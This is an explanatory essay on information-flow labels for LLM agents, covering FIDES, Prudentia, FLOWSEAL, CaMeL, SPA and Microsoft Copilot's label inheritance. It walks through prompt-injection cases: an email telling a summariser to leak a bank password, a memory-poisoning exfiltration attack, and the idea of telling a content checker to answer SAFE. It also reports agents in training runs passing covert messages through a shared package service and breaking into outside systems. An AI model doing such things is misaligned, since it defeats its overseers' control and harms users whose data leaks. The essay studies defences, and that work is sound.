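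### Steering a release

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, ask whether an attacker could compromise a release mechanism and extract more than its designers intended. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, show the danger in one line, where x and y are public and z is secret:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

If a program checks x before declassifying z, an attacker who can change x decides whether the release happens, and one who can get another secret copied into z decides what is released. Myers and colleagues call a declassification robust if attackers can affect neither whether it happens nor what it releases. An attacker who interferes with a robust program learns no more than one who only watches it, so a reviewer has to examine only what the program releases when nobody is attacking it.

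Integrity labels make it possible to check this condition by requiring that both the data to be released and the decision to release it be trusted. In the scheme that pairs trust (T or U) with secrecy (L or H), the salary letter is (T, H) and meets the first requirement. The digest of the letter and a web page is (U, H) and does not, because whoever wrote the page may have influenced its contents. Myers and colleagues put the check in a compiler and proved that any program that passes is robust.

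Under this condition, integrity creep also makes secrets harder to release. The assistant can no longer make a robust declassification once its context is untrusted, so someone has to endorse what it has read or decide on the release in its place.

Kolluri and colleagues describe their rule for sending data as a robust declassification. It allows data to go to someone who isn't a permitted reader if the decision to send it is trusted. The rule also requires trusted values for some of a call's arguments, and whoever writes the policy chooses which. Suppose B asks the assistant to send an accountant a summary of today's mail, and a separate model writes the summary. One email, from an attacker, tells that model to include B's bank password. B's decision to send the summary is trusted, but the attacker has changed what it contains. The check stops the message only if the policy requires a trusted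 message body as well as a trusted recipient.

Some sensible programs cannot satisfy robust declassification. On a login page, for example, a stranger's guess determines what the response reveals about the password. Myers and colleagues therefore add endorsement, which lets the programmer mark a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable. They call the resulting guarantee qualified robustness, which is weaker because it gives attackers limited influence over releases. Neither guarantee establishes whether a release is wise. A program that publishes everyone's salary is robust as long as attackers cannot influence the release.

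### People who click "allow"

Many LLM agents leave the decision to the user. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, reads data freely but asks the user to approve its other actions. This works only if people consider each request before answering.

The best large-scale evidence comes from web browsers. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to users in the spring and early summer of 2013. They counted how often users went on to the site anyway:

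| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at malware and phishing warnings, although security experts often claim that users ignore every warning. Laboratory studies had seemed to support that claim. In one, between 55% and 100% of participants clicked through, depending on the browser and the site.

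The SSL figures are closer to what an agent's user is likely to face. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas a harmless but badly configured site can also trigger an SSL warning. Users of both browsers bypassed SSL warnings most often. When over-tainting causes a request for approval, the action is usually harmless too, so users may learn to expect "allow" to be the right answer.

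Repeated warnings may also affect clickthrough rates. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the same warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. That user's clickthrough rate would be 50% in Firefox, which would show two warnings, and 90% in Chrome, which would show ten. Part of the gap between the browsers may therefore come from how often each shows a warning, not from users' carelessness. Akhawe and Felt also suggest that Chrome's users may have tired of the warnings, and they found that users paid less attention where warnings were more frequent. According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, they advised designers to limit the number of alerts.

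The study is limited evidence about agents. It covers only people who agreed to share usage data, and it could not determine which SSL warnings were false alarms, so some users were probably right to click through. A browser warning also interrupts a visit to a website, whereas an agent asks about a step in a task the user has just given it, which users might be even readier to approve.

### Prudentia asks less often

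If frequent prompts wear out attention, an agent can try to need fewer of them. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, does this by taking the label rules into account when it plans. In earlier designs, the model that chose the actions did not know the rules and discovered them only when a call failed. Prudentia changes this in three ways:

1. The description of each tool tells the model which rule applies to it, and the agent keeps track of its own context label. The model can therefore predict which calls will need approval.
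2. Before the model reads untrusted text that the system has kept out of its context, it has to justify the read and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.
3. When it does read such text, it can either ask the user to endorse it or accept an untrusted context.

The third change can replace many approvals with one. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each requiring an action that is allowed only in a trusted context. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve each action. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can carry out all ten tasks without asking again. If the agent only has to summarise the email, it can skip the endorsement, because no later action will need a trusted context.

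Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a way to declassify a whole document. They argue that whether private data may be released depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve individual calls instead.

They tested Prudentia on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and counted the approvals that each design needed in the tasks it completed. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

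| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels added, otherwise the same | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The approval figures are averages over five runs, and the last is calculated from the 2.9-fold reduction that Kolluri and colleagues report. Prudentia needed only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES here, but it finished more tasks without any. With a different model, o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals to FIDES's 36.8 but completed slightly fewer tasks overall, 73.2% against 75.7%. On WASP, a test with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, it needed no approvals and blocked every attack. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

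These figures measure how often the agent would interrupt someone, not how well that person would decide. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that failed the label check in runs without attacks. They assumed that a human would approve those calls and would stop any harmful call. Their concern about confirmation fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts they approve, is a reason to doubt that a human would stop every harmful call.

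A mistake can also do more harm when B endorses a whole document. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list and B endorses the email without noticing, the agent may carry out that item along with the rest. With separate approvals, B would see that request on its own, but by then might be approving prompts without reading them. Which design is safer depends on whether B reads one long email more carefully than eleven short prompts, which Kolluri and colleagues did not test. They leave the design of the prompts to future work, but suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, since an attacker cannot alter the labels.

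### A model as the judge

FLOWSEAL gives most release decisions to a language model and leaves fewer to people. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks all messages to blacklisted ones. For anyone else, it calls a separate model, the content checker, with the protected records the agent has read and the message the agent wants to send. The checker returns SAFE if nothing in the message derives from the records and BLOCKED otherwise. It gives no reasons, because they could leak information. If the result is BLOCKED, the agent can request the data owner's consent.

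Ordinary program code runs the check on every outgoing call, so an attacker cannot talk the agent out of it. Shim and colleagues consider this the main advantage over agents that rely on privacy instructions in their prompts. They wrote three attacks on such agents. In the first, the attacker asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page, which does not look like a request for private information. In the second, the attacker lists true and false facts about someone and asks the agent to delete the false ones, which confirms the rest. The third splits the request from the answer, so that an email asks for a one-word reply while a shared page asks for the details. The table gives the share of private items that leaked, first with a detailed set of consent rules in the prompt and then with FLOWSEAL:

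| Attack | Rules in the prompt | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and answer on separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

To measure the checker's contribution, Shim and colleagues replaced it with a fixed answer. When the answer was always SAFE, the agent completed 79.4% of harmless tasks, but the shared-page attack leaked 24.9% of the private items. When the answer was always BLOCKED, 1.3% leaked and the agent completed no harmless tasks. The real checker preserved most of the agent's usefulness and prevented almost all of the leakage, so its judgement matters a great deal.

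Shim and colleagues prove that no data derived from a protected record reaches an outsider unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. They report that it does err, mainly by missing secrets that the agent has rephrased or buried in longer sentences. They also expect trouble from an attacker who splits one fact across several messages that each look harmless. An agent whose message is blocked can also reword it and try again, giving the checker more chances to err. If the checker missed a given leak 1% of the time, independently at each try, the leak would get through within ten tries about 10% of the time.

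An attacker might also deceive the checker. The checker does not see the conversation, but it does read the proposed message, and the attacker may have influenced the wording. The message could include an instruction to answer SAFE. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, and they designed their three attacks against agents with rules in their prompts, not against the checker. The low leak rates are therefore weak evidence of how the checker would perform against an attacker trying to fool it. A release decided this way is not robust by the standard of Myers and colleagues, because untrusted text can affect whether it happens.

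FLOWSEAL can also be too cautious. In another test, the requests were legitimate and the owner would have agreed to share the data if asked. FLOWSEAL's agent delivered 32.7% of the items, while agents with four other defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%. It asked for consent less often than the others, so some of the data stayed private only because the agent didn't ask the owner.

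## Why agents that read many sources suffer most

In the FLOWSEAL tests, reading one private record meant that every later message to an unfamiliar recipient needed a release. An LLM agent reaches this point sooner than most programs because everything it reads goes into a single context, and the model receives that whole context each time it chooses an action.

### Labels in the agent loop

Costa and colleagues describe a labeled version of the ordinary agent loop. Every message in the conversation has a label, whether it comes from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. The context label is the join of them all. In simplified form, the program around the model does this at each turn:

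```
context label        := context label ⊔ label of the newest message
label of the reply   := context label
label of a tool call := label of the reply (function name and every argument)
if the call fails the policy check, stop
label of the result  := label of the call ⊔ labels of all data the tool may read
stored data that the tool may write takes the label of the result
```

The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start at the bottom of the lattice, trusted and public. Suppose B asks the assistant to look up a train, summarise the salary letter, and then tell A that the office opens at nine:

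| Message | Its label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B's request | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| Call: fetch the timetable from the web | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| Result: the timetable | (U, L) | (U, L) |
| Call: open the salary letter | (U, L) | (U, L) |
| Result: the salary letter | (U, H) | (U, H) |
| Call: tell A the opening time | (U, H) | the check refuses the call |

The payroll office's letter is labeled (T, H) in the mailbox, but the copy in the conversation is untrusted because text on the timetable page could have influenced which letter the assistant opened. The last call carries both restrictions even though B typed the opening time in the request.

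The context therefore behaves like one process with a floating label. An LIO program can hold a sealed value and decide later whether to open it, but this basic loop puts every tool result straight into the conversation, which raises the label immediately. Costa and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the design. For this reason, FIDES, *APPA* and CaMeL, which runs the model's plan through a policy-checking interpreter, all keep some data out of the context.

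Starting a new conversation clears the context label, as starting a new job did in ADEPT-50. An agent can't do that mid-task without losing what it has read. If the program has the model summarise a long conversation, the summary inherits the label of everything it replaces.

### The argument and its weak points

Four premises support the claim that agents suffer more from label creep than other software:

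1. Any text in the context may affect anything the model writes.
2. No known tracker inside the model is both sound and more precise than the join.
3. Agents read many sources, and the sources carry different restrictions.
4. Agents have to act after they have read.

If all four hold, the context label will often be too high for a useful action by the time the agent attempts it.

Most text in a context probably has no effect on any particular output. A weather forecast seldom changes a payment, so labeling the payment as if it might is usually too restrictive. But the author of the forecast page may be trying to change the payment, and the fact that most forecasts are harmless doesn't protect against that. The case for less restrictive labels is stronger for confidentiality when nobody is attacking, because a message about office hours would normally read the same whether or not a salary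 letter was in the context. Even then, the program around the model can't confirm this from the message alone.

Tracking labels is harder in a language model than in the programs in earlier sections, where a monitor can follow the statement c := a + b and label c with the tags of a and b. The model computes each word of its reply with arithmetic that mixes the whole context, so a tool that followed every number through that arithmetic would mark each word with nearly every tag. Its labels would be sound, but no more precise than the join of the input labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats that join as the only safe assumption at present.

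It also lists three lines of research that could overturn the second premise. Graded labels could record how much information each output carries about each source. Researchers could remove or alter one input and measure how the agent's actions change. Or they could extract a simpler algorithm that behaves the same way from the model's internals, and run ordinary tracking on that. Methods for estimating real influence already exist, but a wrong estimate can leave an output with too low a label. Even a perfect tracker would not help when the output does depend on the restricted source.

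The number of sources matters less than how often one of them brings a new restriction. Suppose each source independently carries a restricting tag, such as "payroll", with probability 0.1. The chance that the context is still free of the tag after n reads is 0.9ⁿ:

| Sources read | Chance that the context is still clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

If each source independently has a 10% chance of carrying a tag, the context is more likely than not to carry that tag after seven reads. With four such tags, each independent of the others, label explosion in the sense of labels that cover everything has about a 60% chance of occurring after 20 reads and a 98% chance after 50.

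The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If only one source in a hundred carries the tag, the context stays clean through 50 reads about 60% of the time. Restricted documents tend to be read together, since an assistant working on salaries opens several payroll files in a row. If sources came in groups of five with the same label, 20 reads would be four independent draws, and the context would stay clean 66% of the time. For the integrity label of an agent that browses the web, 0.1 is far too low.

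The fourth premise fails whenever the agent can send first and read afterwards, but that works only if B knows all the actions in advance. In an example from Costa and colleagues, B asks the assistant to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, and the assistant has to read the list to find out what to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the similar examples of an agent that learns to use a programming interface from its documentation and one that follows links it finds on a web page. An agent that only reports back to its own user avoids this problem, because Costa and colleagues count such replies as inconsequential.

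The AgentDojo tests by Kolluri and colleagues give the best indication of how often this happens. Even without an attack, the agent that had labels but no other help needed an approval or failed in about two-thirds of its tasks. AgentDojo emphasizes actions such as sending payments and messages, so an agent that mostly answers questions should do better.

### Six documents and one summary

Labels made of reader sets give a finer picture of what an agent loses. B works in an office of eight people, A to H, and asks the assistant for a summary of plans to move to a new building. The assistant reads six documents:

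| Document | Who may read it | Who may read a summary of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| Minutes of a meeting | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Quote from a removal firm | A, B, C, D, G | A, B, C, D |
| Staffing memo | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Budget | B, C, D | B, C |
| Lawyer's advice on the lease | B, E, F | B |

Suppose an assistant summarizes six documents, each with at least three permitted readers. Only people allowed to read all six may receive the summary, and here that leaves only B. C is excluded despite being allowed to read five of them. B remains because the assistant reads only documents that B may read.

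B can't get round this by telling the assistant to send the summary to C. The removal firm's quote came from outside the company, which makes the context untrusted too, so the looser sending rule of Kolluri and colleagues no longer helps.

Suppose each of B's seven colleagues may read any given document with probability 0.8, independently. The chance that a particular colleague may read all six documents is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so on average fewer than two of the seven could receive the summary. Real permissions are less random, because a team's documents usually have the same readers. The set of permitted readers shrinks fastest when an agent works across teams, which is also where a summary would save people the most reading.

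If B only wants to announce the date of the move, which is in the project plan, the label {B} is too restrictive, because all eight people may already read that date.

### Memory, shared files and other agents

The calculation with 0.9ⁿ covers a single conversation, but many agents keep notes from one conversation to the next. Suppose the assistant reads five sources a day. If it starts each day with an empty context, there is a 59% chance that the context is still clean at the end of the day. If it instead loads a memory file each morning and adds to it each evening, then by the end of the tenth day it has read 50 sources, directly or through its notes, and the chance that its context is still clean is 0.5%.

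Leaving memory unlabeled would avoid this problem but is dangerous, as an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app shows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a malicious document or website could get instructions into the app's Memories feature, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. The app then sent everything the user discussed to the attacker's server, in the address of an invisible image. If the stored entry had carried U, every conversation that loaded it would have carried U too, and a check on outgoing requests could have stopped the leak. But the assistant would also have been untrusted from the first message of each of those conversations until somebody found and deleted the entry.

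Shared files spread labels between agents, just as the spelling dictionary did between office workers. An assistant at H that books a room leaves an H entry in the shared calendar. If the calendar has one label for the whole file, every agent that later looks up a meeting rises to H.

When one agent sends another a message, the message carries the sender's context label, and the recipient adds that label to its own. An agent's label rises even if it only passes messages on, because the text goes through its context. Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody has labeled. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs exchanged messages through a shared service for downloading software packages, although the runs were supposed to be separate. They later broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A label system that did not cover the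 package service's writable storage would not have tracked those messages, so the agents' labels would have been too low.

### A simulation of agent networks

Designers of a multi-agent system can choose how many agents it has, which tools each one has, and which agents may talk to each other. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much these choices can achieve when nothing ever lowers a label.

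Most of the tests used 1,000 randomly generated tasks of 20 tool calls each. Some calls need the results of others, and the simulation assigns calls to agents at random. There are two labels, L and H. A chosen number of calls are sensitive, and making one permanently raises an agent's label to H. When a call needs a result that another agent holds, the result travels by the shortest route through the network, and every agent on the route takes on the result's label.

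Gregory and colleagues measure utility loss as the share of tool calls that run at H or bring H in. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the loss is at least 20%. If seven other calls happen to run in agents that are already at H, it is 11/20, or 55%. To separate the effect of the network from that of the task, they subtract the loss in an ideal network, which links two agents directly whenever one needs the other's result and has no other links. The difference is the excess loss. These are the figures for five tool-using agents and four sensitive calls:

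| Network | Links | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh (every agent linked to every other) | 10 | none |
| Ring | 5 | about 3 percentage points |
| Hierarchy (two managers under a supervisor) | 7 | about 4 |
| Star (every agent linked to a central one) | 5 | about 5 |

The star topology does worst, probably because every exchange passes through the central agent. Once that agent handles one sensitive result, it passes the label H on with everything it forwards afterward. Many real systems have this shape, with a lead agent that distributes work and collects the results.

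Loss fell as networks became denser, meaning that more of the possible links between agents were present. Gregory and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.96 between density and loss, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. Loss also rose with the average number of steps between agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. These correlations cover only nine networks, five of them random graphs generated by the same method. They also follow closely from the rules of the simulation, in which a longer route exposes more agents, so they are weak evidence of how strong the relation would be among real agents.

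The choice of network mattered more in longer tasks. In tasks with a single sensitive call, the excess loss grew as the total number of calls rose from four to 20.

Raising the number of agents from five to 20, with ten sensitive calls, reduced the loss. Each agent then makes only about one call on average, so an agent that rises to H affects little besides its own work. Dividing the work this way isolates the agents, but someone has to monitor every link, and the number of links in a mesh grows from 10 to 190. A random network that includes each possible link with 30% probability has 70% fewer links on average and can come close to the mesh's performance. In the star, ring and hierarchy, total loss fell as agents were added, but excess loss mostly rose.

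Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as one banking agent that handles all the financial data, reduced the loss in every network. It helped the ideal network most, so the gap between it and the others widened.

The simulation used no language model, and its agents did no actual work. Counting calls at H only approximates the number of lost calls. It can overcount, because the assistant can summarise the salary letter and save the summary to B's private notes entirely at H without failing any check. It can also undercount. If the last of 20 calls sends the result to a client, blocking it wastes the other 19, but the measure counts it as one twentieth of the task. The simulation is also optimistic in assuming that no context passes between an agent's unrelated calls. A real lead agent would usually send the next worker some instructions, which would carry the lead agent's label.

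Gregory and colleagues conclude that better structure reduces the loss but cannot remove it, so agents will also need declassification. This holds in their model, where even the ideal network loses some calls that were not sensitive in themselves. But the agents in the model never discard anything. The model leaves out agents that read each restricted source in an isolated sub-computation and then return to a lower label, so it does not show how much loss would remain with that design.

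### The highest label wins in Microsoft's Copilot

A simple version of the context label is already in wide use. Administrators of Microsoft's office software can define sensitivity labels, such as General, Confidential and Highly Confidential, and rank them by priority. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in that software, displays the highest-priority label among the data behind its latest chat response. New content that Copilot creates in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook follows the same rule. In an example from Microsoft's training material, a proposal that draws on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief about competitors becomes Highly Confidential. The proposal also takes on that label's protection settings, which may include encryption that limits who can open it. Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks across several apps, applies labels in the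 same way.

According to Microsoft's release notes of July 1, 2026, as reported in Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026), files that Copilot generates now take the highest label in their source data, and Copilot notifies the user if it can't apply one. An inherited label replaces a lower-priority label, even one that a user chose by hand, but never a higher-priority one. If Copilot can't apply the inherited label, for instance because the destination file is read-only, it leaves the text out.

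The rule restricts agents that employees build themselves the most. A builder can upload up to 20 files for an agent to draw on, and Microsoft gives the uploaded content the highest label among them, or the organisation's default label if that is higher. Only people with the right to extract text under that label can use the agent. If 19 files are General and one is Confidential, a colleague without rights to Confidential material can't use the agent even to ask about the other 19. If each file had a 10% chance of being Confidential, only 12% of agents with 20 files would be free of this restriction, as in the example of the 20 reads.

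Taking the highest-priority label gives a true join only when each label admits only some of the readers admitted by the label below it. Microsoft says that a higher priority "usually" means more restrictive permissions, but an organisation could have one label that admits only the personnel department and another that admits only the lawyers. If the lawyers' label has the higher priority, a document made from both kinds of source gets that label, and the lawyers can read personnel data that was closed to them. Intersecting the two sets of readers would admit only people in both departments.

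Users can replace an inherited label, and can remove it unless the organisation makes labels mandatory. This reduces creep by letting the person who finds the label inconvenient declassify the document. Copilot also does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, so text from a confidential chat can enter a new document without raising the document's label.

Microsoft departs furthest from reader sets in Channel Agent, which answers questions inside a Teams channel. Channel Agent checks whether the person asking may extract text from the source files, but not whether everyone else in the channel may, so it can post a summary to people who couldn't open those files. Microsoft warns the person asking that this can happen, and administrators can turn the agent off. Under the reader-set rule, Channel Agent could post a summary only if everyone in the channel could read every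 source, and in a large channel few summaries would pass.

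## Keeping labelled data out of the agent's context

A context label rises when the model that chooses the next action reads restricted data, but the model does not always need to read that data. The program around the model can store a restricted letter under a name such as letter_1 and put only the name into the conversation. The model can pass the name to a tool, and the program substitutes the letter's text when it runs the tool. The name does not depend on the letter's contents, so it carries no restriction and the context label does not rise.

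LIO programs similarly pass sealed values around, and toLabeled is the precedent for opening one in a separate computation. But much of an agent's work is reading prose, and something has to read a letter to summarise it. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the program stores its answer in another variable. Even if a malicious email persuades the quarantined model to forward the mailbox, the model has no tool for doing so.

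### Variables in FIDES

A program that hid every tool result would also hide harmless data that the planning model could use. FIDES hides data only if showing it would raise the context label. With P for the context label and D for the label on the data, Costa and colleagues use this rule:

```
if D ⊑ P:   show the data to the planning model
otherwise:  store the data and its label in a new variable,
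            and show the model the variable's name
```

The program applies the rule to each part of a result separately. In an email from a stranger, the date that the mail server added may be trusted, while the subject and body are not. If the context is trusted, the model sees the date and a variable name in place of each of the other two parts, so it can still pick out the latest message. If the context is untrusted and the email is not secret, the model sees the whole email, because showing it would not change the context's label.

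Variables also let a call and its arguments have different labels. In the basic loop, the function name and every argument carry the context label. In FIDES, a trusted call can have an untrusted argument that came from a variable, and a policy can set separate requirements for the call and its arguments. For a function that sends messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring that the decision to call it and the recipient both be trusted, while allowing untrusted text in the message.

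The planning model can also read a variable with a tool called inspect. The contents then enter the conversation and the context label rises, as in the basic loop.

### Three emails and one summary

Suppose B asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to C. Outsiders may have written any of the emails. Following the steps that Costa and colleagues give for a task of this kind, the assistant proceeds like this:

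| Step | Call that the planning model writes | What the planning model then sees | Integrity of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read the three latest emails | the names of variables that hold the emails | T |
| 2 | ask the quarantined model to summarise those variables | the name of a variable that holds the summary | T |
| 3 | send that variable to C | a confirmation | T |

At step 3 the program replaces the name with the summary, which carries the label U, and checks the call. The decision to send and the choice of recipient come from B's request, so a rule that allows untrusted message text accepts the call. In the basic loop, the emails would have entered the context at step 1, and a rule that requires a trusted context would have rejected step 3. FIDES would also reject the call if the planning model opened the variables and wrote the summary itself.

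Keeping the context trusted also lets the agent use the looser sending rule again, since that rule requires a trusted decision to send. The agent could not use it for the summary of the office move after reading the removal firm's quote. With the six documents in variables, B could have the summary sent to C, who would then receive, on B's authority, whatever the summary took from the lawyer's advice.

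As with the summary for the accountant, an attacker who wrote one of the emails can still influence the text, for example by telling the quarantined model to return an empty summary. But the quarantined model cannot reveal B's salary, because it received only those three emails. Requiring the message text to be trusted would block every summary of outside mail.

### When the next step depends on the hidden text

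In the summary task, the planning model can choose all three calls without knowing what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. Let S(d) be the set of call sequences, each with its final reply, that complete the task when the stored data is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d

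A task is data-independent if a fixed sequence of tool calls can complete it, with variable names standing in for the hidden text. Every other task is data-dependent. For example, if B says "if one of these emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar", the agent should call the calendar tool only if the inbox contains such a request. An agent that can never read the contents of its variables can reliably complete only data-independent tasks.

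FIDES can do the calendar task while revealing very little to the planning model. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting, and allows only yes or no as an answer. Constrained decoding, which stops a model from generating anything outside a given format, enforces this limit. The planning model then opens the one-bit answer. If it is yes, a second query extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which goes to the calendar function without the planning model seeing its contents. The answer could also be a choice from a fixed menu, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

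Once the planning model has opened the answer, the context label has to record that an outsider influenced something in the context. FIDES therefore adds the form of the data to the label. The forms are ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes/no through a fixed menu to free text. A policy can accept the label (U, yes/no) for a calendar entry and still reject (U, free text), because an attacker can flip a yes/no answer but cannot fit an instruction into it.

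The added part of the label records only the widest form received, so a context that has received a hundred yes-or-no answers has the same label as a context that has received one. The label therefore does not show how small releases add up.

A menu also works only if someone can list the possible actions in advance. That rules out the tasks in B's to-do app, which the planning model has to read for itself, so the context label rises unless B endorses the list. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand to find how common this is:

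| Task area | Fixed calls are enough | Fixed calls and a quarantined model are enough | Next step depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Messaging | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

About a fifth of all the tasks are data-dependent, but the share is above 40% in banking and messaging.

Data that stays visible to a planning model can also reveal information about hidden data. Costa and colleagues show a run in which a user asks for Alice to be added to the chat channel with the fewest messages. Variables hide the channel names and the messages, but the number of variables in each channel's list is still visible to the model. It picks the shortest list and adds Alice to that channel, whose name never enters its context. The context stays trusted, yet anyone who can post messages can change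 the counts and so influence which channel Alice joins. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which does not cover this kind of influence.

### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent loop on AgentDojo, using two OpenAI models that were current in early 2025. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, averaged over the four task areas:

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
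|---|---|---|
| Basic loop, no label checks | 84% | 84% |
| Basic loop with label checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with label checks | 50% | 61% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES gained 8 percentage points over the checked basic loop with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. FIDES recovered part of the loss caused by the label checks, and more of it with the stronger model. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls.

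The gain varied by domain. In travel, FIDES completed 41% of the tasks with GPT-4o and the checked basic loop completed 73%. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so there was little label creep to prevent and the variables only made the tasks harder. In banking, many tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks blocked as intended.

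Hiding data alone did not provide security. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic loop and 21 against FIDES, which could still open untrusted variables and act on them. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against either agent after manually reviewing the few cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful.

Several choices limit how far these results apply to real use. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a real office has no such list of attacks. They hid data based only on its integrity label, not its secrecy, and they left out constrained decoding, so the test gives little evidence about confidentiality creep or typed answers. Their payment policy also checked whether the decision to pay was trusted, but not whether the account number was. If B asks the assistant to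 pay an invoice, a forged account number in a variable would pass that check.

### Writing the whole plan first

FIDES lets the planning model choose each call after it has seen the visible results of the last one. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, has the planning model write the whole plan as code before the agent reads any data. For B's summary, the code could be:

```
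emails  := read_emails(3)
summary := quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
send_message(C, summary)
```

An interpreter runs the code, and the planning model never sees the values. Girrens and Wang (2026) write in *SPA* that CaMeL attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and checks those records against a separate policy for each tool. They note that these policies can express conditions that a comparison of labels cannot, but the protection then depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

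Code can contain branches and loops, so a plan written as code can handle some data-dependent tasks. For example, it can create a calendar entry if the quarantined model answers yes. But it is limited to actions foreseen when it was written, so it still cannot carry out an arbitrary to-do list.

Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, also writes the plan first, but checks all of it before running any tool. Its plans use a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving stored data, calling a tool, querying the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. Since the language allows no other computation, the checker can work out the label on every value from the text of the plan. When a plan branches on untrusted data, the checker treats both branches as untrusted, because either could run. This prevents the leak in Fenton's example, but SPA can also reject a plan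 because of a branch that would never have run.

If the check fails, SPA ends the request without letting the planning model try again. Girrens and Wang want to prevent a model from adjusting an unsafe plan after each refusal until the checker accepts it.

SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. Suppose the assistant fetches an invoice from Acme on Monday, and B tells it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. SPA stores the invoice with its label and a description that the planning model wrote before the agent fetched anything. On Tuesday the planning model sees only the description, which is enough to refer to the stored invoice. SPA retrieves the text and its label U when the plan runs. The assistant can therefore start each day with a clean context and still use what it stored, whereas reading a memory file every morning would raise the context label at once. The payment still fails,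 because SPA requires every argument of a call to meet the tool's level of trust, and the account number came from the invoice.

That requirement is expensive. Girrens and Wang ran AgentDojo with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, with and without the label checks:

| Measure | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Plans that reached execution | about 81% | about 37% |
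| Attacks that succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The checks stopped about 53% of the runs, mostly because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. Without the checks, only four of 949 attacks succeeded, because the planning model never saw the injected text. On this test, then, the checks lowered utility by 24 points to stop four attacks. The test included few attacks in which a correct plan uses a forged value, such as an account number, and the checks would matter most against those attacks.

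Girrens and Wang also split the 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. The checks lowered completion in these conversations from 62.5% to 35.3%. When an earlier request had stored something the next one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without the checks and 89.9% with them, so the descriptions were usually enough to find the right item. They acknowledge that the attack they used hardly tests instructions that stay in storage until a later request.

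### What the LLMbda calculus proves

FIDES and CaMeL are both designed with separate planning and quarantined models. The LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, leaves this separation to the programmer. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the language one operation that works in a temporary copy of a conversation and another that empties the conversation. A conversation's label is the join of the labels on its messages. If a program has a model read a web page in a temporary copy, the original conversation keeps its old label, and the answer comes back as a separate value labeled U.

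When a model replies with code, the calculus runs the code under the label of the conversation that produced it. If that conversation contains an untrusted page, the code cannot produce a trusted result.

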